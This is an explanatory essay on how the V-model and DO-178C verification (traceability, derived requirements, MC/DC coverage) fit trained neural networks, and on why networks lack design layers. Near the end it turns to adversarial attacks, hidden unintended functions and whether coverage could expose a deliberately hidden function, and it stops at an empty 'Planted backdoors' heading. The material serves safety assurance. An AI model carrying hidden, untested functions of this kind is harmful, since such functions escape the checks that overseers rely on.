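# The V-model's missing design layers in trained neural networks

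## What does the V-model check, and against what?

The V-model is a diagram of how engineers develop and check a complex system. The left arm of the V runs down from a statement of what the system must do, through increasingly detailed written descriptions, to the individual parts. The right arm runs back up, from tests of the parts to tests of the whole. At each level, engineers test against the description at the same level on the left arm. Builders of safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure people, have long organised their work around some version of the V-model.

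Neural networks fit the V-model badly. Engineers can state at the top what a network should do and test the finished network, but an automatic training process produces everything in between, and nobody writes down a design. The value of the missing design documents is easiest to see in a field where engineers still write them.

### The two arms

The left arm begins with users' needs. Engineers turn those needs into requirements, choose an architecture (a division into components with defined connections between them), and describe each component in enough detail for someone to build it. A design layer is a written description at one level of detail between the top requirement and the code. On the right arm, unit tests check each component against its description, integration tests check the connected components against the architecture, and system tests check the whole product against the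 requirements. Finally, users judge whether the product meets their needs.

Engineers usually plan each test while they write the matching document, long before there is anything to run. This exposes flaws in the document early. For example, a requirement to "warn the crew promptly" can't be tested until it gives a time limit, such as "within 0.5 seconds". The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by an American expert committee, gives finding errors early as the goal of the whole process, because errors found late cost far more to fix.

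The V-model seems to have first appeared around 1982 at Hughes Aircraft, while the company was preparing a bid to automate American air traffic control and needed a test strategy that would expose hidden software defects. Engineers in Germany and the United States then independently developed fuller versions in the late 1980s. The German version began as a defence ministry standard and spread to civilian federal authorities in 1992. The American version, designed for satellite systems, was published in 1991. There is still no single agreed V-model, and the names and number of levels vary.

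### An overspeed warning

Take a small piece of aircraft software. An aircraft has a maximum operating speed, here 340 knots, and an alarm must sound if the aircraft exceeds it. The documents and their checks might look like this:

| Level | What the document states | How engineers check the product |
|---|---|---|
| Need | The crew must learn of an overspeed soon enough to correct it | Pilots try the system in a simulator |
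| High-level requirement | The warning sounds within 0.5 s of the airspeed passing the limit | Testers raise the simulated airspeed and time the warning |
| Architecture | One component reads the speed, another filters it, another decides on the alarm | Testers connect the components and inspect the values that pass between them |
| Low-level requirements | Sample the speed every 0.1 s; take the median of the last three samples; warn after two consecutive medians above 340 knots | Testers run each component alone on chosen inputs |

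The median is the middle value of the three, so one wild reading from a faulty sensor cannot set off the alarm.

Engineers can determine on paper whether the low-level requirements satisfy the half-second rule. In the worst case, an overspeed begins just after a sample, so almost 0.1 s passes before the software reads the speed again.

| Time since overspeed began | Last three samples | Median | Consecutive medians above the limit |
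|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | below, below, above | below | 0 |
| 0.2 s | below, above, above | above | 1 |
| 0.3 s | above, above, above | above | 2, so the software warns |

An overspeed that begins at any other moment between samples triggers the warning sooner. The design therefore detects a sustained overspeed within 0.3 s, which leaves 0.2 s for the computer and the loudspeaker. One false low reading during the overspeed adds at most another 0.1 s. If a designer lengthened the sampling interval to 0.2 s, detection could take up to 0.6 s by the same reasoning, and a reviewer could reject the design before anyone wrote any code.

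Suppose the programmer types 350 where the low-level requirement has 340. A tester working from the requirement feeds the alarm component the speeds 330, 330, 345, 345 and 345. The medians of the last two windows are both 345, so the warning should come with the fifth sample. The faulty code gives no warning, so the test fails. The component is small enough that the wrong number is easy to find. A test of the whole system might well have missed the fault. If the simulated aircraft jumps from 300 to 380 knots, for example, the alarm sounds within 0.3 s whether the limit is 340 or 350.

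### Verification and validation

The paper calculation and the unit test are both verification, which means checking that a product meets its written specification. The calculation compares one document with the one above it, and the unit test compares code with a document. Validation means checking that the specification and the product serve the real need. Usage of the two terms varies between fields.

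The overspeed software could pass every verification step and still fail validation. At high altitude, an airliner's speed limit is usually a fraction of the speed of sound, and the aircraft can exceed this limit while its airspeed indicator reads well under 340 knots. Software that applied a fixed limit of 340 knots would give no warning. Comparing the code with its requirements could not reveal the problem, because the requirement itself is wrong.

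### The aircraft software standard DO-178C

Aviation authorities in the United States, Europe and Canada approve commercial aircraft software chiefly on the basis of a standard called DO-178C. RTCA, an American standards organisation, publishes it jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Two NASA researchers, Holloway and Graydon (2018), give a short history of the standard in *Explicate ’78* and reconstruct the argument behind it. The first version dates from 1982. A complete rewrite in 1992 expanded the set of software levels, which now run from A to E according to the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft. A joint committee finished the current version in November 2011.

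DO-178C has a chain of descriptions much like the one in the example. System engineers give the software team a set of system requirements, which the team develops into high-level requirements. In an interview with Wong, *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, the head of Verocel described these as the intended behaviour of the software at its boundaries, which need not reflect how the software is built inside. The team then refines the high-level requirements into a software architecture and a set of low-level requirements, which are detailed enough that a programmer can write code from them without further information.

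Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) explain in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* that these two documents have to be developed together. Engineers can break a requirement into smaller ones only after they have broken the function into smaller functions to which those requirements can apply. For example, the requirement "Take the median of the last three samples" makes sense only after someone has decided to include a filter.

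The level determines how much of this the developers must show. Level D, for software whose failure would have only minor effects, has 26 objectives. Developers must show that the high-level requirements correctly refine the system requirements, and that the finished program satisfies the high-level requirements. Level C, for failures that significantly reduce safety margins, has 62 objectives. Developers must also show that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level requirements, and that both the source code and the running program comply with the low-level requirements. Level B adds, among other things, more checks by someone other than the author. Level A, for failures that could cause deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, has 71 objectives, and Level E has none.

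The design layers' contribution to safety is less obvious than the list of objectives suggests. When Holloway and Graydon set out DO-178C's reasoning as an explicit argument, they first included the low-level requirements in the main case that the software performs its intended function acceptably safely. They later moved these requirements to a separate argument about how much confidence the evidence deserves, and several experts on the standard agreed with the move. On this reading, the main case has two steps, from system requirements to high-level requirements and from there to the running program, and the design layers give reasons to believe that those steps hold. This fits the overspeed example, where only the half-second rule defines success. The low-level requirements let engineers calculate the delay in advance and find a wrong constant.

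In their reconstruction, Holloway and Graydon found no stated reason, in the standard or its companion documents, why meeting many of the objectives should be enough. They recall that committee members broadly agreed on the need for nearly all the objectives but agreed little on why. The practice rests more on experience than on a worked-out theory, so anyone who wants to replace a design layer has to guess part of what it was for.

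DO-178C also relies on a separate safety assessment to determine the software level and examine whether the requirements cover the hazards. Holloway and Graydon warn that a team that follows the standard may correctly implement bad system requirements.

### Traceability and derived requirements

Traceability is the set of recorded links that show which part of one document belongs to which part of the next. The documents are of little use if nobody knows this. Aravantinos and Diehl call any document delivered with the software an artifact, including its code and test results, and a trace is a link between two artifacts. A trace can be as simple as a comment above a function that gives the number of a requirement. The comment proves nothing by itself, but whoever wrote it had to think about why the function is there.

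Developers follow the links both ways. If the requirement for two consecutive medians has no code, someone probably forgot to write it. If a piece of code has no requirement, it may be superfluous, or it may add an unintended function, which is behaviour that no requirement calls for. Suppose the alarm component contained a few lines that muted the warning for ten seconds after a radio call. Every test of the half-second rule might pass if no tester used the radio, but a reviewer looking for the requirement behind those lines would find none. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), the American aviation regulator's guide to the changes in the current version, uses the term "extraneous code" for any code that developers cannot trace to a system or software requirement. Developers can also find such code by measuring structural coverage, which is how much of the code the requirement-based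 tests have exercised.

The links also extend to the tests. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) describes links from requirements to test cases, from test cases to the procedures that carry them out, and from procedures to results. An assessor can use them to confirm that every requirement has a test and that someone ran it. Similarly, NASA's *SWE-052*, a rule for the agency's own projects, requires managers of software in classes A, B and C to maintain links from requirements to design components and from design components to code. For class D, they need only link the requirements to hazards, tests and recorded defects. Class D thus omits the design links, much as Level D in aviation omits low-level requirements.

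Some requirements have no full basis in the document above. The half-second rule does not call for a median filter. The designers added one to avoid false alarms, and it makes the warning up to 0.2 s slower than an alarm that sounds at the first high sample. DO-178C calls such an addition a derived requirement, although in ordinary English that would mean a requirement that follows from another. Pothon explains that a requirement can trace to a higher one and still count as derived if it specifies behaviour beyond what the higher one specifies. Developers must record why each derived requirement exists and pass the requirement to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. Otherwise a programmer's sensible precaution could delay an alarm without anyone responsible for the aircraft knowing.

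### The order of work

A team does not have to work through the V in order from left to right. Many people read it as a timetable because of its layout, and critics have attacked it as rigid for that reason. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that DO-178C prescribes no order for producing the artifacts, so a team may write some requirements, then some code, then return to the requirements. Developers may even leave the traces until the end, though Aravantinos and Diehl advise against it. They must still be able to justify that the final documents, code and tests are coherent. The National Academies likewise describe newer, iterative ways of working that loop through development and use. A team can work like that and keep every relation in the V intact, as long as it updates the affected documents whenever the code changes.

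### Neural networks and their layers

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as the label "pedestrian". It does this in stages called network layers. A typical network layer takes a list of numbers x from the previous layer and computes f(Wx + b), where f is a simple fixed function and W and b hold adjustable numbers called weights. A large network has billions of weights.

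Engineers choose the network layers but leave the weights to training. For a task such as recognising pedestrians, they collect examples labelled with the right answers and define a loss function, which measures how wrong an output is. A program then applies gradient descent, calculating how the loss L would change if each weight w rose slightly and moving each weight a small step in the direction that reduces L. Each w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. After many repetitions the outputs fit the examples well, and the engineers keep the weights but leave the loss function out of the finished product.

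Some words mean different things in machine learning and safety engineering. A network's architecture is its stages of computation and how they connect, while a software architecture also includes each component's job. In machine learning, a validation set is a collection of examples used to compare versions of a network during development, which has little to do with validation in safety engineering. The most confusing word is "layer". A network layer is a stage of arithmetic inside the product, with no statement of its purpose. A design layer is a document that people wrote about the product and can check the product against. The overspeed software has two design layers, its architecture and its low-level requirements, and no network layers.

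## Why does training produce no design documents?

Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss for each weight, so nobody has to say what the weight is for. In the overspeed example, a designer had to describe the median filter in words because a programmer would build it from that description.

Aravantinos and Diehl list the steps of a typical project. Suppose a car must detect pedestrians. Engineers collect street photographs, and people draw a box around each pedestrian. The engineers split the photographs into training, validation and test sets, and keep the test set for the end. They choose a network architecture, a loss function and settings such as the step size η, and a program trains the network. They score the network on the validation set, change the architecture or the settings, and train again until the score is good enough. Finally, they measure its performance on the test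 set and convert it into a program that runs in the car.

With invented figures, this is what they have at the end:

| Artifact | Example | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirement | Detect pedestrians within 50 m in daylight | What the software must do |
| Dataset | 100,000 photographs with boxes drawn on them | The right answers for those photographs |
| Network architecture | 50 network layers and their connections | Which arithmetic happens in which order |
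| Loss function | A penalty that grows as the predicted box moves away from the drawn one | How bad each kind of error is |
| Training settings | Step size, number of steps, random seed, software versions | How to repeat the training |
| Weights | 25 million numbers | Very little |
| Test scores | The network finds 96% of pedestrians in the test set | How often the network is right on similar photographs |

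The random seed is a number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

The engineers did make design decisions. If a reviewer asks why the network has 50 layers, the engineers can answer that 50 scored better than 34. But that reason concerns the score of the whole network and doesn't specify a function for any single layer.

### Tasks that engineers could not break down

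Aravantinos and Diehl argue that engineers generally can't write the missing documents themselves. If engineers could break "detect pedestrians" into low-level requirements, they could program the detector by hand and would not need a network. People turn to networks where such attempts have failed. In computer vision, networks outperformed methods that engineers had designed by hand over decades. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore attribute the missing documents to the kind of task rather than to neural networks themselves.

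Low-level tests are missing too, because a tester can feed numbers into one network layer and read its output, but no document gives the correct output. The top of the V remains, since a network needs high-level requirements like any other software. The behaviour specifications that developers publish for large language models belong at that level.

The argument doesn't cover every network. An engineer could train one to imitate the overspeed alarm, perhaps to save computing time, and the low-level requirements would still exist. The argument also shows only that people have failed to find a decomposition, and one may still exist. Aravantinos and Diehl write that networks produced "more relevant decompositions" than engineers had. If so, a trained network may have a structure that someone could describe, even though nobody described it before training.

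### Can a dataset serve as a low-level requirement?

Aravantinos and Diehl propose substitutes for the missing design documents. DO-178C defines low-level requirements by what a programmer needs to write code, so they ask what the training program needs to produce a network. In their scheme, the training dataset, the network architecture and the training settings together replace the low-level requirements and the software architecture. The handwritten code that runs the network and the weights replace the source code. The validation and test sets replace the high-level tests, but nothing replaces the low-level tests.

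The substitutes fit the wording of the definition, but they do much less than a low-level requirement does. For example, an overspeed alarm might be trained on recordings of steady flight, each labelled "warn" or "don't warn", with no speeds between 335 and 355 knots. An alarm with its limit at 340 knots would label every recording correctly, and so would one with its limit at 350. Someone who reads "340" in a low-level requirement knows that the alarm should warn at 345, but someone who reads the dataset has to notice that it doesn't cover that speed.

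For a single speed limit, the engineers could cover the borderline cases by adding recordings at 339 and 341 knots. But a photograph has millions of numbers, and nobody knows how to list all of its borderline cases. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, a set of slides on self-driving cars, Koopman and Wagner (2016) call the training data the de facto requirements and ask how anyone would know that these requirements are complete. The National Academies still list the need for better tools for specifying data requirements as a research gap.

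A label also constrains the product less than a requirement does. Engineers may accept a pedestrian detector that gets 4% of its training photographs wrong, but they would not accept an alarm that violated 4% of its low-level requirements.

Aravantinos and Diehl try to narrow the gap with two more artifacts. The first is a domain coverage model, which lists the situations that the dataset should contain. If the requirement is just "urban context", every photograph traces to it, so the links don't justify any particular photograph. The model therefore divides "urban" into situations such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and each photograph traces to one entry. An entry with few photographs may reveal a gap in the data. The model is a written description below the high-level requirement, but it describes streets and leaves out how the software recognises a person. A 2019 safety conference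 rejected the paper, and its appendix reprints the reviews. One reviewer objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirement.

The second artifact is a record of trial and error, in which engineers link each version of the network to the previous version and its score. They then justify a version by showing that it did better than the one before. Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer could cheat by delivering the last version and claiming that it was the first.

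### Networks with equal scores

If a dataset worked like a low-level requirement, two networks that fit it equally well should behave alike. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues tested this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) by training the same network many times, changing only the random seed. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many different networks that score about equally well on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data.

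They first illustrate the problem with a simple model of an epidemic. Let I be the number of infected people, S the number who can still catch the disease, N the population, β the transmission rate and D the average time a person stays infectious. Then

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D.

Early on, almost everyone can still catch the disease, so S is close to N and the equation reduces to dI/dt = (β − 1/D)I. Early case counts therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. If that difference is 0.1 per day, the transmission rate could be 0.2 with an infectious period of 10 days, or 0.6 with a period of 2 days. At the peak, about 15% of the population is infected at once in the first case and about 1.5% in the second.

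D has a stated meaning, so epidemiologists can measure it in patients and choose between the pairs. Engineers have nothing comparable to measure for a weight in a pedestrian detector, because the weight has no stated meaning.

For the main image experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet. They then tested the copies on ordinary and altered photographs.

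| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Contrast strongly altered | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Brightness strongly altered | 60.7% | 0.3 points |

The copies' scores varied 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on altered ones. Even on ordinary photographs, two copies gave different answers about 16% of the time. A larger classifier trained on far more data was more accurate throughout, but its scores still varied, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast.

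The language experiment used BERT, a model with 340 million weights. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies from scratch and adapted each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting 100 models agreed about equally well with human judgments, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. Each model then rated how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between the difference in the two ratings and the real share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some models and only 0.3 in others.

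BERT is much smaller than current language models, so these figures may not carry over to them. But the experiments show that a dataset, an architecture and a loss function can fail to determine important behaviour. Aravantinos and Diehl include the random seed in their training settings. With all those settings fixed, the artifacts in principle determine the weights, but an engineer still can't tell from the seed how the network will treat a pixelated image.

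### Why engineers trust compilers

Engineers already rely on programs that nobody reads. A compiler turns source code into machine code, a long string of numbers that means little to most programmers. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports that Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's director of AI, called trained networks "Software 2.0". The name suggests a comparison in which the dataset is the source code, training is the compiler, and the weights are the machine code. By that comparison, unreadable weights might be as acceptable as unreadable machine code.

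A correct compiler preserves the behaviour of the source code for every input. If the source code warns above 340 knots, the machine code must do the same. If the machine code warns only above 350, anyone can prove the compiler wrong by entering 345. Engineers can therefore review the source code and apply what they learn to the machine code.

Gradient descent reduces the average loss on a set of examples, so if the recordings leave out speeds from 335 to 355, the training program can work correctly and still produce an alarm with a limit of 350. Two correct compilers may produce different machine code from the same source program, but both versions do what the source prescribes, whereas two training runs on the same dataset can produce networks that behave differently, as the seed experiments show. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), a study of the main safety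 standard for car software, notes that this makes it hard to debug a network or reuse an earlier safety assessment.

The comparison does hold for the last step of a project, when engineers convert the finished network into a program for the car. They can check whether the program gives the same outputs as the network, as it should. Aravantinos and Diehl add that even ordinary code generators need some argument before anyone should trust them, though people can at least inspect the code they produce.

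### Software that nobody documented

Plenty of ordinary software has no design documents either. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote to software engineers, Shaw (2026) says that designers often fail to record their intentions, which may survive only as oral history within a project. Documents that do exist quickly go out of date.

For most of this software, someone could still write the documents. A programmer who added a median filter can explain that a faulty sensor kept setting off the alarm. If the programmer has left, a colleague can find a function called "median" in the code and make a good guess at why it was added. The guess might be wrong, but the programmer did have a reason. But nobody chose the value of a particular weight in a pedestrian detector. The only reason anyone can give for it is that it helped to lower the loss, and the same is true of every other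 weight.

Shaw also gives reason to be cautious about recovering a design from code. She describes several papers from a 2026 software architecture conference that used AI to do this. The tools largely succeeded in finding the modules and their dependencies, but largely failed to find the abstractions that led the designers to that structure. Shaw considers the reasons behind a structure much more important than the structure itself when judging whether software suits its purpose. Even a perfect map of a network's parts might therefore leave out the information a reviewer needs most.

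### Systems built from several networks

A self-driving car can contain many networks and still have a design. One network might find objects in the camera image, another might predict where they will move, and ordinary code might choose a path. Engineers can write down what passes between these components, for example "pedestrian, 12 m ahead, moving left", and test each component separately. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) recommends splitting networks into smaller ones with smaller tasks for this reason.

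So Aravantinos and Diehl's argument applies to the individual network. Engineers can often divide driving into parts, even if they can't divide "recognise a pedestrian" any further.

End-to-end training removes the divisions between components. One network receives camera images and produces steering commands, and its loss function measures only the commands. The network may still detect pedestrians somewhere inside, but no document records where, and none of its internal connections has to carry a signal that a tester could interpret. If the car stops when a pedestrian is at a zebra crossing, the tester can't easily tell whether it reacted to the person or to the crossing. Koopman (2018) recommends observation points in the architecture so that vehicles "pass the right tests for the right reason".

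Developers have a reason to accept the loss of design documents, since any fixed message between components discards information. A list of objects might record a ball in the road but omit the open garden gate beside it, and the two together suggest that a child may follow. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel conclude that end-to-end learning is not trustworthy enough and that conventional design can't cope with the complexity, so they favour combining the two.

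### Does machine learning break the V-model?

In their 2016 slides, Koopman and Wagner ask, "What breaks when mapping full autonomy to safety V model?" One answer is that the requirements and high-level design are implicit in the training data, so engineers have nothing explicit to trace to the tests. Another is that some tests aren't repeatable, but their example is a path planner that makes random choices, which it could do without machine learning.

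Koopman's argument depends on the purpose of tests, which is to check whether a careful development process worked. The slides use New York's taxis, with about one critical crash per 134 million miles, as a benchmark. A self-driving fleet would have to drive about 401 million miles without a critical crash to show with 95% confidence that it does at least as well. Testing on that scale is rarely practical, so safety standards require a careful development process too. In a 2017 keynote abstract, Koopman argued that with incomplete or unknown requirements and designs, "we're building systems that can't be validated".

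Others have reached milder versions of this conclusion. Borg and colleagues held workshops with Swedish car engineers, who confirmed that the car standard largely conflicts with the nature of neural networks. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2025) write that the V-model is reaching its limits for systems with AI, but they extend it rather than abandon it. Europe's aviation regulator has proposed a W-shaped version. It is fair to say that the V-model breaks in the middle, but the requirement at the top and the test of the whole system remain.

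In a LinkedIn post reproduced on the web page *ai safety*, Koopman says that automated training also removes a check on the requirements. Engineers who work out a detailed design push back when a requirement is ambiguous or likely to cause trouble. People who label the data may still provide some of this check, since someone has to decide whether a man pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian, but they encounter only the ambiguities that appear in the photographs they label.

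## Which checks are lost without design documents?

Pushback against bad requirements is only one of the checks that disappear with the design layers. The others concern the product itself.

### Testing the parts separately

An automatic braking system might have one part that classifies the road surface, one that estimates the distance to an obstacle and one that interprets the driver's use of the pedals. If each part has 100 cases worth testing, testers need 300 unit tests, plus some integration tests. If they can test only the whole system, they may need a test for every combination of cases, or 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 tests. A fourth part of the same size would add only 100 unit tests but multiply the number of combinations by 100.

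The million combinations are an upper limit. If the distance estimate doesn't depend on the pedals, for example, many of them are redundant. Testers can leave these out only if they know this, which they would normally learn from the architecture document. In an end-to-end network, almost any part of the input can affect almost any later calculation. A network that works on wet roads and at short distances may still fail at a short distance on a wet road when the driver's foot is on the accelerator.

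Unit tests can miss mismatches between parts. If one part reports distances in metres and the next expects feet, both can pass every unit test, so the 300 tests are not enough without the integration tests.

Developers of an end-to-end network run fewer than a million road tests, so they estimate its failure rate from a sample of situations. This works well only when the required failure rate is not very low.

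### Locating a fault and judging a change

If the braking system fails to stop for a cyclist on a wet road, engineers can replay the sensor recordings and read the messages between the parts. They might find that one part correctly detected the wet road, but another gave a distance of 60 m when the cyclist was 20 m away. They then know to check the distance part and its input data. They have no such starting point in an end-to-end network, because no document specifies the correct values between its layers.

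The usual remedy is to add photographs of cyclists in the rain and train the network further. Gradient descent may then adjust any of the weights, including those that help the network to recognise children in sunshine. Engineers who repair a conventional distance part can follow the trace links to the requirements and tests that the repair may affect, but a network's weights have no such links. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Europe's aviation regulator intends to treat changes strictly. Even if developers only move a finished network to a different computer, they must analyse which safety objectives to reassess, and the earlier certification doesn't automatically carry over.

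After retraining, the only safe assumption is that anything may have changed. This may be tolerable for a pedestrian detector, because a computer can quickly rerun a large set of stored photographs. It is more serious for a system that needs flight or road tests. Stored photographs also cover only the situations that someone thought to include, and D'Amour and colleagues showed that networks with equal test scores can behave differently in other situations.

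### Reasoning from parts to the whole

Engineers could work out the overspeed alarm's worst-case delay on paper because each component had a stated behaviour. Without such statements, they depend much more on end-to-end tests.

A short derivation shows how far those tests can go. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still plausible after a run without failures, set this probability to 5%:

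(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure probability were higher than 3/n, a run of n tests without a failure would have less than a 5% chance of happening. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the probability is at most about 3/n. Koopman and Wagner's figure for self-driving taxis follows from the same rule, since three times 134 million miles is about 400 million miles.

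Aviation's usual target for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion flight hours. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives one way to derive this number. If 100 aircraft of a type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, they accumulate about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 10 systems and each could fail catastrophically in 10 ways, there are 100 possible failures to prevent. For none of them to be likely during the fleet's life, each must occur less often than about once in a billion hours (10 million × 100).

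With the 3/n rule, the necessary testing looks like this:

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | With one system running | With 10,000 systems running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 18 minutes |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 34 years |

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using a slightly different calculation. They assumed a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times as strict. With 10,000 copies running continuously, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

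Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could test a program, repair it and extrapolate from the improvement. They used data on a program whose probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after experimenters removed the first bug to 0.0008 after they removed the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program. Testing becomes less productive as it goes on because the remaining bugs so rarely cause failures.

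Even the 3/n rule is optimistic, because it assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that nobody changes the product. Thirty frames from one second of video are not 30 independent trials. If engineers retrain a network after 2 billion failure-free hours, they can't add the next billion hours to that total, because they are now testing a different network.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini made a similar case against relying on tests for such demanding targets. They returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found that the basic message still held. Faster computers had made it feasible to simulate far more hours of operation, but that makes it more important to know whether the test oracle, which decides if each output was right, can be trusted. Checking a pedestrian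 detector against a billion real photographs would require a billion reliable labels. A simulator can provide reliable labels because it places the pedestrians itself, but its images may differ from those of a real street.

Design documents don't fully overcome the limit. Rushby explains that the American regulator certifies only complete aircraft and engines, because many dangerous situations come from unexpected interactions between supposedly separate systems. In one incident, false signals from a thrust reverser, which helps slow an aircraft after landing, led the slats to retract during takeoff. Slats are surfaces on the front of the wing that provide extra lift. Rushby hopes engineers can make reasoning from parts to whole more reliable by allowing components to interact only through strictly controlled channels. Engineers would still have to think of the right properties and specify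 them correctly.

End-to-end tests may be enough when the reliability target is modest. A tool that sorts holiday photographs can fail once in a thousand times without hurting anyone. 3,000 trials without a failure would support the claim that it fails no more often than that, even if nobody knew how it was designed.

### Structural coverage in ordinary software

End-to-end tests also tend to miss unintended functions, since testers rarely check for behaviour that nobody asked for. In ordinary software, engineers can find the code behind such behaviour by measuring structural coverage, the share of the code that the requirement-based tests run.

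Consider software that releases extinguishing gas into an aircraft's cargo hold. The requirement is to release the gas if the sensors detect both smoke and heat, or if the crew press a button. A single test that releases the gas might run the whole line of code containing this decision, so counting lines is a weak check. For Level A aircraft software, testers must achieve modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. They must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough here:

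| Test | Smoke | Heat | Button | Gas released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the smoke, tests 1 and 3 only in the heat, and tests 3 and 4 only in the button. Testing every combination of these three conditions would take eight tests. With ten conditions, 11 tests are often enough, instead of 1,024.

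A programmer might add "or workshop mode is on" so they could test the valve, then forget to remove it. Tests written from the requirement never switch workshop mode on. The coverage report therefore shows that no test has demonstrated the effect of this condition, and someone has to find out why it is there. This check works because the tests come from the requirements. A tester who wrote tests from the code would add one for workshop mode, reach full coverage and notice nothing wrong.

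Rushby identifies three purposes that MC/DC can serve. It makes testing thorough, forces engineers to write requirements detailed enough to have nearly the same branches as the code, and exposes code that appears unreachable. Experience has shown that such code may run in a situation the requirements did not anticipate.

Testers learn very little from measuring code coverage on a neural network. All the code for f(Wx + b) runs whether the photograph shows a pedestrian or an empty road, and only the numbers differ. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can give 100% coverage. If a network had learned to ignore people in yellow coats, it would have no extra line of code for that behavior, so the coverage figure would not show whether testers had checked for it.

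### Does neuron coverage find faults?

Researchers have tried to measure coverage inside the network instead. A neuron is a unit in a network layer that produces one number, its activation. *DeepXplore* (Pei and colleagues, 2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. If a set of photographs pushes 600 of 1,000 neurons above the threshold, the coverage is 60%.

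Neuron coverage at least distinguishes small test sets from large ones. In the *DeepXplore* experiments, a few inputs exercised 100% of the code but less than 34% of the neurons. On three networks that read handwritten digits, a standard set of 10,000 test images exercised 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons.

Others proposed finer measures. One divides each neuron's range of activations into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another imitates MC/DC by measuring whether a change in the sign of one neuron can independently change the sign of a neuron in the next layer, as *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) explains. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides a tool that calculates six measures, including the one based on MC/DC.

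Neuron coverage resembles MC/DC only to a limited extent. "Smoke detected" appears in both the code and the requirement, so an engineer who finds a gap in coverage can check it against the requirement. A neuron has no corresponding requirement. If the tests never activate neuron 412, engineers can look for an image that does, but they cannot tell whether the neuron should be there. Neuron coverage can therefore show only how varied the tests are, and experiments would have to test whether this kind of variety helps to find faults.

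In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether higher neuron coverage helps tests find more faults. They took adversarial attack algorithms, which alter an input until a network gets it wrong, and added a term that rewarded higher coverage. The resulting tests found fewer faults, the altered inputs looked less natural, and the networks' wrong answers were more concentrated on a few labels.

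Other results also suggest that coverage is a poor guide to a network's quality. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment by Yan and colleagues, who used coverage to generate tests and then retrained networks on them. Coverage rose, but the quality of the networks did not rise accordingly, and generating the tests with a standard adversarial attack worked better. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that coverage is only weakly related to how well a network withstands such attacks.

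Earlier successes may have come from the way researchers produced their high-coverage tests, which was often to search for inputs that would fool the network. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) presents preliminary evidence that this search found the faults and coverage contributed little. The debate continues with *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), a critical review of a newer measure that accounts for how activations are distributed in each layer.

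Most of this work counts wrong answers, not unintended functions. Even so, if high coverage doesn't reliably help testers find ordinary mistakes, it is weak evidence that they would have found a deliberately hidden function.

### Planted backdoors

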